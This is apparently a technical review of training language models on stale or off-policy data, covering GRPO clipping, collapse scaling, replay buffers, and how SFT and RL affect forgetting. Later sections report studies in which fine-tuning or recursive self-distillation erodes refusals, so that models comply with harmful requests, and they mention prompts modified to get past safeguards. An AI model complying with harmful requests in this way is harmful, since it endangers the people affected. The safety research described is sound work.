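Developers of language models use old data mainly to save time. Generating responses one token at a time can take around 80% of total training time, according to *ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026). In synchronous training, no update can start until the longest response in the batch is complete. When Tian and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on eight processors, some were idle for up to 60% of each iteration.

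Asynchronous training avoids most of this waiting. Some processors generate rollouts continuously while others update the model. The generating processors receive new weights only every few updates, so the rollouts are already stale when training uses them. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Asynchronous RLHF* with rewards based on human preferences. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to follow instructions, asynchronous training was 40% faster than synchronous training and reached the same final performance. Of the algorithms they compared, online DPO, which learns from pairs of responses ranked by preference, tolerated old data best. Larger models also tolerated it better.

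A rollout can age both while the model is writing it and while it waits for the trainer. If version $v$ of the model wrote the rollout, the trainer had reached version $c$ when it was complete, and the trainer uses it at version $j$, then

$$\text{policy lag} = j - v = (c - v) + (j - c).$$

For example, if version 100 starts a response that is finished at version 103 and used for training at version 108, the lag is 8 updates, 3 during writing and 5 during waiting. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) found that training on older rollouts slowed early learning in Qwen3-8B, most clearly with a maximum lag of 8. The paper's method discards some finished rollouts when too many are waiting, and it matched the accuracy of synchronous training with 47.1% less processor time. It doesn't simply discard the oldest, because harder problems tend to need longer responses,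 which age more during writing. A plain age limit could therefore shift training toward easier prompts, so an experiment that varies the limit may change the prompts as well as the age of the data.

### Group relative policy optimization

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the behavior policy writes a group of $G$ responses, and a program gives each one a reward $r_i$, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then compares each response with the rest of its group:

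$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

A small constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero. If two of eight responses are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantage is +1.73 for each correct response and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

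Each token also has its importance-sampling ratio $\rho$ (current policy over behavior policy). Training maximizes the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A_i,\;\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big),$$

where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. The standard version also includes the usual KL penalty. *Stable Asynchrony*, a 2026 paper on training with stale rollouts, omits this penalty, like several earlier systems, because it holds back learning.

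Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the behavior policy gave a token a probability of 10%. If the token belongs to a good response, training raises its probability until it reaches 12%. Above that, the clipped term is smaller and no longer depends on $\rho$, so the token no longer affects the update. If the token belongs to a bad response, training lowers its probability until it reaches 8%. Clipping limits how far the model moves on one batch of fresh data, where every ratio starts at 1, but when the data is stale some tokens are already outside the range before the update begins.

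### What clipping leaves uncorrected

Clipping acts only on tokens whose ratio would move further from 1. If a token in a bad response is now three times as likely as it was, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the token counts with triple weight. A few such tokens can dominate an update.

The ratio also covers only the token sampled from the behavior policy, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stale but Stable*. Suppose the behavior policy gave three possible next tokens probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, and the current policy gives them 50%, 1% and 49%. If the rollout contains the first token, its ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect, although 48 percentage points of probability have moved from the second token to the third.

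Even the chosen token's probability ratio can leave the clipping range, because all tokens share the same weights and an update for one token changes the probabilities of others. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that clipping places no hard limit on the ratios. Clipping also does not remove the covariate shift.

When the lag is large, clipping can also hold the model near the wrong reference point, because it discourages moves away from the behavior policy, which may by then be much worse than the current one. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes how AReaL, an asynchronous training system, handles this by using the behavior policy to correct for the source of the data and a separate policy as the center of the clip range.

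### When training collapses

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured how much staleness GRPO tolerates without further correction. They trained two small Llama chat models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 math problems. The generating processors received new weights every $S$ updates, so the lag rose from 0 to $S-1$ and then returned to 0. They combined three values of $S$ with four learning rates $\eta$, and counted a run as collapsed when the average reward on its rollouts dropped suddenly and severely. The table shows the update at which each run collapsed, which was the same for both models.

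| Synchronization interval $S$ | $\eta = 10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

The product $S\eta$ was at most $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ in every stable run and at least $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ in every collapsed run. The largest stable learning rate is therefore roughly proportional to $1/S$. Suppose a developer trains stably with $S = 8$ and $\eta = 2 \times 10^{-7}$, then doubles the interval to 16 to save time. The product doubles to $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$, and the run collapses at update 160. Halving the learning rate to $10^{-7}$ returns the product to $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$, and the run is stable.

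Between synchronizations, the weights move by roughly the number of updates times the learning rate, so this product limits how far apart the two policies can move. Song and colleagues prove, under local smoothness assumptions, that the error from staleness in each update is at most proportional to the distance the weights have moved. The proof limits only the size of the error. In their model, collapse also requires the errors to keep pushing in the same direction after each synchronization.

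The time of collapse followed a different rule: it was $3.2 \times 10^{-5}/\eta$ updates whatever the interval, so a lower learning rate may only delay the failure. At $S = 32$, reducing $\eta$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ moved the collapse from update 32 to update 320. But at $8 \times 10^{-8}$, the 3-billion-parameter model was still stable after about 1,400 updates, more than three times the number after which the rule predicts an unstable run would collapse. Some unstable runs improved on both training and test problems before losing these gains, so a run may still be unstable after a long period of rising reward.

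The measurements are too coarse to show that the match across intervals is as exact as it looks. Song and colleagues recorded collapse only when the generating processors received new weights, so at $S = 32$ every recorded time is a multiple of 32. The main experiment also had only one run per setting, although three runs of the larger Llama model at $S = 32$ collapsed at the same recorded times. Qwen3-8B followed the same timing rule at $S = 16$, the only interval tested for that model, but took twice as long to collapse as the Llama models at the two highest learning rates. The exact thresholds therefore depend on the model and its training setup.

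### Correcting the updates

*GAC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) looked for a warning sign of collapse in the training updates. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained synchronously, successive updates pointed in nearly unrelated directions. With stale rollouts, they often pointed in similar directions. Plain GRPO collapsed around step 220 at a lag of 8, step 150 at a lag of 16 and step 130 at a lag of 32.

Their remedy, gradient alignment control (GAC), measures the cosine similarity between each gradient and the one before it. If the similarity is low, GAC leaves the update unchanged. At moderate values it shrinks the part of the gradient that points in the previous gradient's direction, and at high values it skips the update. The table shows average accuracy on seven math tests, in percent.

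| Model | Synchronous GRPO | Plain GRPO, lag 16 | GAC, lag 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.9 | 21.4 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.9 | 32.9 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8 | 48.0 | 53.7 |

GAC thus recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy with equally old data. At a lag of 32, its training reward also stayed stable, while plain GRPO collapsed. The similarity measure is less useful as an alarm, because in Song and colleagues' experiments it stayed low for a long time in runs just beyond the stability limit and rose only shortly before they collapsed.

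Yang and colleagues changed the clipping instead. In each batch, their method finds the tenth of tokens whose probabilities have changed most and narrows the clip range for them, but only on the side where the token's ratio has moved away from 1. If a token's change, measured as the logarithm of its ratio, is twice the threshold for this group, an upper limit of 1.2 becomes 1.04. They tested the method on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which uses only some of its subnetworks, called experts, for each token. Their best combination used the adaptive clipping, GSPO, and a technique that makes the trainer use the same experts as the generator. It scored 35.83% on a math contest at a lag of 1 and 34.79% at a lag of 8. Without the adaptive clipping, the scores were 34.00% and 33.13%, so the clipping added less than 2 points. Plain GRPO and plain GSPO both collapsed at a lag of 8 after more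 than 400 steps. These scores are from each run's best checkpoint.

The effect of staleness also depends on the loss. *AsyncOPD* (2026) tested stale rollouts in on-policy distillation and found that training was fairly robust to them with forward KL divergence, which averages over the teacher's probabilities for the next token. Training was vulnerable with reverse KL because it averages over the student's own probabilities, which change as training continues.

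### Replay buffers that forget

The methods so far normally train on each rollout once. Reusing rollouts from a replay buffer saves more generation time but makes the data older. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) removed every rollout older than 10 training steps. They kept all the fresh rollouts in each batch and added half as many old ones, favoring those with large positive or negative advantages.

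On five math tests, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had an average accuracy of 29.43% with replay, up from 27.77% with plain GRPO. The 1.66-point gain is smaller than the 2.25-point standard deviation across the three runs with replay, but the two smaller models also improved, by about 0.6 points each. Two simpler buffers had the same age limit but could replace fresh rollouts with old ones. With these, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 26.94% and 25.95%, both below plain GRPO.

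When Yoo and colleagues raised the age limit from 10 to 60 steps with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 16.58% to 15.28% in single runs. Clipping offered little protection, because fewer than 1% of the ratios for replayed data fell outside the clip range even at the higher limit. Ratios within the range therefore don't prove that old data is harmless. The advantages also stay fixed at the values they had when the model wrote the responses, so a formerly rare success keeps its large weight even after the model can solve the problem easily.

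A gentler approach is to use old rollouts less often. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, start from the effective sample size, the number of fresh samples that would be as informative as $n$ reweighted old ones. It is at most

$$n\,e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the current policy and the behavior policy. At a divergence of 1, a thousand old rollouts are worth at most 368 fresh ones. Assuming that divergence grows steadily with age, Ma and colleagues multiply each rollout's priority for replay by $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$, where $\Delta$ is its age in training steps. With their usual setting of $\tau = 500$, the priority halves about every 347 steps.

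They used REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO, to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. The best success rate was 50.8% with fresh data only, 33.6% with ordinary prioritized replay and 74.2% with the age discount. The two replay methods differ only in the discount, so ordinary replay did worse because it reused old data too often. The gain over fresh data is harder to interpret, because replay also added two updates for each round of new rollouts. The discount also has to suit the task. On a box-pushing puzzle, the best score was 2.30 with the discount's parameter $\tau$ set to 500 and 1.50 with it set to 1000, and training failed at 1500.

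Tian and colleagues' system caps the replayed share of each batch, gives replayed rollouts a lower weight and sets a maximum age for them. If half the batch is old and each old rollout counts half as much as a new one, old data contributes a third of the update. Training throughput rose by up to 2.06 times over earlier systems, with comparable or better task performance.

### What could happen to refusals

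Most of these results are about reward or accuracy on math problems, puzzles and search tasks. They show that stale rollouts can ruin training and that several corrections can prevent this. But a model's refusals can get weaker, get stronger or stay the same while its math improves. Yoo and colleagues and Yang and colleagues also started from base models, which had no refusal training to lose. A limited search found no experiment that measures refusals, harmlessness or another behavioral constraint at several levels of staleness.

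The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, whose models lost less performance on other tasks when the researchers resampled the training answers each epoch. But those models were trained with SFT, and safety was only part of the average score. There are therefore only untested hypotheses, given below, about how staleness affects refusals in reinforcement learning.

Stale updates might weaken refusals without affecting the reward. If a bad update damages the model's math, later rollouts get lower rewards and training can repair the damage. Training has no similar way to repair refusals when the prompts include no harmful requests. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* shows that accuracy can hold steady while the current policy moves further from the behavior policy. With the paper's own method, accuracy stayed between 46.32% and 46.64% as the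 synchronization interval grew from 8 to 128 updates, even though the gap between the policies widened. However, that gap is between two recent versions of the model on math prompts, so it need not affect refusals. Any hidden damage might also soon show up in the reward. In a *Stable Asynchrony* run at a lag of 10, a sudden jump in KL divergence came with an abrupt drop in reward.

Another hypothesis is that when training includes harmful requests and rewards the model for refusing them, stale rollouts delay the correction of new failures to refuse. Suppose the behavior policy always refused a certain request, but the current policy complies 10% of the time. A fresh group of eight responses would include at least one harmful answer 57% of the time ($1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$), and GRPO would then penalize it. A stale group contains eight refusals with equal rewards, so every advantage is zero.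 Training on this prompt could not correct the problem until newer rollouts arrived, and a longer lag would give the problem more time to grow.

Replay might instead protect refusals. If one response in a group of eight is harmful and the other seven are refusals, the harmful response has an advantage of −2.65 and each refusal has +0.38. Yoo and colleagues' buffer would replay the harmful response about 2.6 times as often as any one refusal, repeatedly training the model against it.

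A developer could test these ideas by repeating Song and colleagues' experiment and giving the model a set of harmful prompts at every synchronization. Their Llama chat models would suit this because they already have safety training. The developer should compare checkpoints with equal math reward, since a longer interval requires a lower learning rate, which can itself reduce forgetting. The checkpoints should also come from before any collapse, because nonsense from a collapsed model would lower the attack success rate.

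## Learning a new task from the model's own answers or another model's

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, as Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Later experiments also found this effect but differ on its size. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, caused substantial safety loss in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful data did. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues found comparatively modest damage from ordinary harmless data, and argue that larger losses occur when the training answers override the model's own tendency to refuse.

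These experiments used ready-made datasets, whose answers came from people or other models. They don't show whether a model would keep its refusals better if it learned the same task from its own answers.

### Borrowed answers, stored answers and reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues varied the source of the training answers. They trained four Llama and Qwen chat models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on one task at a time: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the Countdown puzzle. They used SFT on correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, SFT on correct answers the model itself had written before training began, or GRPO. The GRPO runs updated the model immediately after each batch of answers, so the data was strictly on-policy.

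The table shows the two larger models' gain on the target task, followed by their average drop on five other tests, both in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement. REINFORCE does not use GRPO's group comparison.

| Model and target task | SFT, borrowed answers | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
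| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

GRPO never lowered performance on the other tests by more than 3.4 points, while SFT on borrowed answers lowered it by between 5.6 and 38.5. In the last row, Qwen gained slightly more on Countdown from REINFORCE than from SFT and lost nothing on the other tests, while SFT lowered its performance on them by 29.2 points. This makes it less likely that REINFORCE causes little forgetting only because the model learns little from it. REINFORCE also protected the model without GRPO's way of calculating advantages, so that method is not the explanation. The runs without a KL penalty rule out the penalty too, except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

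The average includes two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, but Chen and colleagues publish no separate scores for them. The average drop of 36.4 points over five tests could come entirely from falls of about 61 points on each of the three ability tests, with no change in safety. Under GRPO the average stayed flat, but safety could still have fallen if other scores rose.

The damage from SFT appears to have been very general. On AlpacaEval, a separate test of conversation, the larger Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6% to 0% after SFT on borrowed Countdown answers, but was 42.0% after GRPO. A model that can no longer hold a conversation may do badly on a safety test for reasons that have little to do with refusals.

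Training on borrowed answers is more directly comparable to training on stored answers, because both use the same loss function. For the two smallest models, Chen and colleagues report each average drop with the KL divergence between the starting and trained models on the target task. The table shows the drop first, then the divergence.

| Model and target task | SFT, borrowed answers | SFT, own stored answers | GRPO |
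|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.2 / 61.1 | 6.9 / 52.4 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 28.9 / 48.4 | 34.6 / 39.3 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 24.2 / 1254.7 | 25.3 / 796.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 6.2 / 47.8 | 3.0 / 25.0 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 / 9.2 | 14.0 / 3.0 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 / 846.6 | 19.5 / 896.1 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

Training on the model's own stored answers did less damage than training on another model's in three of the six rows and more in the other three, so which model wrote the answers made no consistent difference. Sampling new answers each epoch had a larger effect and prevented most of the forgetting.

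The model in training may not need to write the answers itself. Chen and colleagues also saved the answers that a model produced during a GRPO run and used them for SFT on a model that had not written them. This SFT produced slightly smaller gains than GRPO and only slightly more forgetting.

### Forward and reverse KL

Chen and colleagues explain the gap between SFT and RL through the two directions of KL divergence. For distributions $p$ and $q$ over responses,

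$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The average is over $p$, so each response is weighted by how often $p$ produces it. If $\pi^*$ is the target policy for training and $\pi$ is the model, then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$ is the forward KL and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$ is the reverse KL.

Suppose the target policy gives each of two answers half the time, while the model gives the first 99% of the time and the second 1%. The forward KL is about 1.61 and the reverse KL about 0.64. The forward KL is larger because it weights the second answer by how often the target gives it, whereas the reverse KL weights it by how often the model does. Minimizing forward KL therefore tends to spread the model's probability over all the answers the target often gives (mode-covering), while minimizing reverse KL can leave it concentrated on only some of them (mode-seeking).

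SFT minimizes forward KL, since raising the log-probability of responses drawn from $\pi^*$ lowers $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$ by the same amount. RL with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ minimizes reverse KL. Its optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ the reward and $Z(x)$ the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The RL objective equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$ plus a term that doesn't depend on the model.

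By this reasoning, RL should cause more forgetting, because a mode-seeking model could abandon its old behavior for the new task. To see why it doesn't, Chen and colleagues simulated training with bell curves. The target had a large "old" curve centered at −3 for existing abilities and a smaller "new" curve at 3.5 for the task. They measured forgetting as the loss of overlap with the old curve, on a scale from 0 to 1.

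When the model was a single curve, it could reach the new region only by leaving the old one. By the time its overlap with the new curve had risen by 0.9, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old curve under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. In this case, the model forgot less under forward KL, the objective that resembles SFT.

The researchers then gave the model two curves, one near the old abilities and one at 0.5, partway to the new task. Reverse KL moved the second curve to the new task and left the first largely intact. Forward KL also took probability away from the first curve, and lost 0.12 of the old overlap for the same gain of 0.9. This second simulation is probably closer to a real language model, which has many modes.

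The comparison between the objectives is uneven, though, because the forward run that lost 0.12 used a learning rate of 0.15 and the reverse run used 0.01. With forward KL at 0.01, the model forgot less but failed to learn the new task. With reverse KL, the model also began to forget when the researchers put the new task further from the second curve. On-policy training may therefore protect old abilities mainly when the model can already do the new task some of the time.

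### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model, whatever the method. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on math, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings each for SFT and GRPO and no KL penalty. The GRPO models kept their other abilities much better than SFT models with the same accuracy on the new task.

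The researchers then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods, and the best they found was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, measured on prompts from the new task. They tested it most thoroughly on a small image classifier trained to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. A quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the classifier and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the weights explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure used.

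On-policy training stays close to the starting model because it can only reinforce answers that the model already gives. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly by one method 40% of the time and by another method 10% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. Discarding the wrong answers leaves the two methods in a ratio of 4 to 1. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among all policies that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, here $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A teacher that always uses the second method is just as accurate, but its divergence is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. (The proof uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$, the opposite direction to the one that best predicted forgetting. In the digit task this direction explained 93%.)

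If this account is right, training on the model's own fresh answers doesn't in itself prevent forgetting, and data from another source should work as well if it keeps the model equally close to its starting point. Two experiments support this. In the digit task, SFT on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused less forgetting than RL did. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting.

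Training a model on its own answers does not guarantee a small change. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on MMLU, SFT on stored correct answers from the starting model moved the 1-billion-parameter Llama almost ten times as far as GRPO did. This is unexpected, because those answers are samples from the nearest policy that is always correct, so training on them should barely move the model. The likely reason is that SFT trains repeatedly on the same few answers and can push their probabilities well above their original frequencies.

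The distance a model moves in training also doesn't reliably predict which of the two kinds of SFT causes more forgetting. In four of the six rows of the table above, the data that moved the model further caused less forgetting. Over all rows and methods, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52. Pooling tasks with very different KL scales may lower that correlation, but it can't explain the reversals within rows. Noise might explain some of those reversals, since each divergence was estimated from 100 examples.

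It is even less clear whether the rule extends to refusals, which Shenfeld and colleagues did not test. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that limiting KL on the current task prevents forgetting only if the new data is close enough to the old. A harmful request has little in common with a chemistry question, so limiting KL on chemistry questions may not preserve refusals. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned safety-trained Mistral and Qwen models on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and tracked the safety score as the KL divergence grew. When they changed the earlier safety training, the score fell more slowly over the same range of KL divergence, so KL divergence alone does not determine how much safety is lost.

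Another possible cause of forgetting is that the model learns the demonstrator's style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows, for a simple classifier with one-token outputs, that SFT can disrupt old predictions even if every demonstration is correct, because the model also fits the demonstrator's preferences among equally correct outputs. RL has no such preferences to copy, since its reward treats all correct outputs alike. An earlier method, described in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024), has the model rewrite each reference answer in its own words before fine-tuning, partly to preserve safety alignment. This would reduce the problem, but the answers are rewritten only once, so they match the model's current outputs less closely as training continues. The results for stored answers suggest that this can still cause forgetting.

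### When only the writer changes

SFT and RL differ in their loss and learning signal as well as in the source of the text, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the source. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, avoided this problem by using distillation. They trained students with 1 billion parameters to match teachers with 8 billion, on text generated by either the teacher or the student. In both cases the teacher supplied its full probabilities for every next token. They also varied the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate independently.

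The learning rate determined most of the forgetting. At $10^{-5}$, the students' average score on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At $5\times10^{-5}$, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Who wrote the training text mattered much less, and on Countdown the students that learned from the teacher's text forgot slightly less at nearly every learning rate. With forward KL, the low rate also gave top accuracy on the new task, so avoiding forgetting did not mean giving up accuracy. Chen and colleagues' SFT models, by contrast, could not reach their target accuracy at a low rate.

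This contradicts the view that on-policy data inherently preserves old abilities, but it may be compatible with RL's advantage. In distillation, the student imitates the same teacher no matter which model generates the text. In RL, the model is trained on its own correct answers, so the policy it moves toward depends on where it started. Fresh data could therefore help in RL by selecting a nearby target, but have little effect in distillation, where the teacher already fixes the target. The students had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

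Who wrote the training text did matter for one side effect. When Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish, nearly all the students also switched to Spanish, except those that trained on their own text with reverse KL, which mostly continued in English. This combination might also keep a student from picking up a teacher's more dangerous habits, but the researchers didn't test that.

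### Harmful answers after training with verifiable rewards

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (2025) directly measured safety after RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a math answer or a piece of code is correct. They compared six RL-trained models and two SFT-trained ones, some already public and some they trained themselves, with their starting models on five sets of harmful prompts. On average, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by 3.2 points after RL and rose by 24.75 points after SFT. They conclude that RL with verifiable rewards maintains safety guardrails.

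The average for RL combines quite different results. Weighting the five sets by their number of prompts closely reproduces the published averages, and gives these changes for each model:

| Starting model | Training | Change in ASR (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on math (REINFORCE++) | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on math (GRPO) | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL on math (GRPO) | +2.6 |
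| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on code (GRPO) | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on math (GRPO) | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL on math (GRPO) | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | +34.3 |

Both decreases come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the prompts in BeaverTails, the largest of the five sets. It refused so few prompts to begin with that its runs can't be used to test whether RL preserves refusals. The three runs that began with instruction-tuned models are more informative, and the ASR rose in all three. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 9.9% to 15.7% on BeaverTails, an increase of nearly four standard errors. Training with verifiable rewards therefore seems to have weakened safety a little, though much less than SFT did from the same starting model.

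The training data may explain part of that difference. The RL model learned from grade-school math problems, while both SFT models learned from reasoning examples distilled from other models. The RL model may also have stayed safer because it hardly changed. Accuracy on AIME24, a hard math contest, rose from 13.3% to only 16.7% after RL, compared with 60.0% for OpenThinker and 53.3% for s1.1.

That can't be the full explanation, because RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on another math test from 64.6% to 78.2% while raising its ASR by only 2.6 points. But Qwen2.5-7B is a base model that gave harmful answers to 26.1% of the BeaverTails prompts before RL, so this result is an imperfect test of whether training erodes safety.

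### The covariance argument

Cho and colleagues also offer a theory of why verifiable rewards should be safe. They treat each response as following one of several paths, such as answering at once or first considering whether to help. On a given prompt, path $r$ succeeds with probability $g(r)$ and is safe with probability $s(r)$. Training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies the probability of each path by $w(r)=e^{g(r)/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. This is the optimal policy from the section on KL, applied to paths. The average safety then changes by

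$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w]}.$$

Suppose two paths start out equally likely. One always succeeds and is safe 80% of the time, and the other never succeeds but is always safe, so average safety is 0.90. With $\beta=0.5$, the weights are $e^2\approx7.39$ and 1, which raises the successful path's probability from 50% to about 88%. Average safety falls to $0.88\times0.8+0.12\times1.0\approx0.82$. The covariance between weight and safety is about −0.32 and the mean weight is about 4.19, and their ratio gives the same fall of 0.08.

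A smaller $\beta$ makes the change larger. Cho and colleagues used 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter model. In the example, that value would give the successful path almost all the probability and lower safety to 0.80.

If success and safety are statistically independent, their covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. Otherwise, the researchers prove that safety changes by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ measures the distance between the new and old path probabilities. In the example with $\beta=0.5$, this bound is 0.76, about ten times the actual fall in safety. With a very small $\beta$, the bound is 1, which allows any change in safety.

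The independence assumption is easy to satisfy within a single prompt. On a math problem, almost every path is safe, so $s$ hardly varies and the covariance is close to zero. On a harmful request, the math reward is zero whatever the model does, so $w$ is constant and the covariance is exactly zero. The formula therefore predicts almost no loss of safety on either kind of prompt.

But the proof finds the best policy for each prompt separately, as if a model could change its math answers without affecting its refusals. A real model uses the same weights for both, so if answering immediately works well on math problems, the habit may carry over to harmful requests. The theory leaves out this possibility. If each prompt could be treated separately, SFT on math would not erode safety either, since the math datasets contain no harmful requests. Cho and colleagues do not measure the covariance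 itself, and the small changes after RL could also come from small updates.

### Fresh answers that weaken refusals

A model can also lose its refusals by training only on its own current outputs. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) used the same model as teacher and student. They added a harmless phrase to the teacher's prompt and trained the student to match the teacher's token probabilities without the phrase. After each update, the new model became both teacher and student. The training prompts were 20 harmful requests, all of which the starting models refused or answered safely.

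On SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, Qwen3 14B complied with 31% before training. Compliance rose to as much as 73% when the student wrote the training text and 97% when the teacher wrote it. A phrase that told the model not to help caused no such rise. With feedback from a simulated user who accepted and praised the refusals, compliance still reached 55% on the student's text and 64% on the teacher's.

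Even the teacher was the current model with an extra phrase in its prompt, so none of this text was old or from another model in the usual sense. The teacher's text had a larger effect, but this is only weak evidence that the source of the data matters, because those runs also used forward KL while the others used reverse KL. The results also show the model near its least safe point in training, because the researchers chose the epoch with the highest combined score for unsafe behavior on two benchmarks.

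The repetition probably matters because each round starts from a teacher that has already drifted, so small shifts can add up. A fixed copy of an earlier model can give the student a stable target to return to. In the Thinking Machines experiment, the teacher was a fixed copy of the original model, and training with it restored most of the lost instruction following.

Ordinary training on a model's own answers may be less risky than these results suggest. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' preliminary runs, randomly generated harmless prompts did not produce the effect. Harmless prompts produced it only when the researchers selected them to do so. On-policy training with those selected prompts raised SORRY-Bench compliance to 53% for Qwen3 14B.

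### Mixing in stored safety examples

Stored data written by another model can protect a model's safety constraints during fine-tuning if it contains refusals. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and added up to 1,000 examples from a stored safety dataset, whose responses a different language model had written.

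They first compared four kinds of safety example, adding 50 of one kind at a time. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harm more than the other kinds, such as safe but cooperative replies to harmful requests. The researchers then chose refusals evenly from different categories of harm and compared them with a random sample of the safety dataset. In the table, the harm score runs from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severe) and covers 700 harmful prompts. The ASR is measured on SALAD-Bench prompts modified to get past a model's safeguards.

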